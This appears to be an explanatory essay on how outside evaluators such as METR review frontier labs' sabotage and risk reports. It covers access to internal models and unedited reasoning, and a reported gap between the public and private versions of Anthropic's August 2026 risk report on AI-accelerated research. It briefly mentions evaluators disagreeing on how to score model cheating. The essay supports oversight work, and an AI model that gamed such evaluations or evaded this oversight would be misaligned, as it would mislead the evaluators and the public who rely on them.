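For a review of an earlier sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR (2025) internal documents, written replies and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, which could help an outsider find weaknesses that a polished report might omit.

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning. METR (2026) later said that this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Stein-Perlman's complaint about access is therefore less true than it was in 2024, at least for these four companies.

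In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending the company. METR's criticism of the February risk report suggests that this pressure hasn't silenced METR, though outsiders can't rule out a subtler effect.

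### A public and a private account of the same evidence

The public can also lose information without any visible redaction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the consultant Markus Brinsa, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

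Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the company's threshold is a doubling.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR, which had read the private version of the report, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

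Anthropic's answer to the conflict between secrecy and accountability is to let a few trusted evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify. These are her own views, not METR's.

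The disagreement is partly about whether the methods are already good enough. Private audits of company accounts work reasonably well because accountants largely agree on how to do them, but evaluators still disagree about how to score cheating, how large a safety margin to add and when a hint invalidates a result. If METR and Anthropic misinterpreted private evidence in the same way, nobody else could catch the mistake. Publishing the number of runs, the budgets and the interventions would let outsiders catch some of these mistakes without exposing how Anthropic trains its models.
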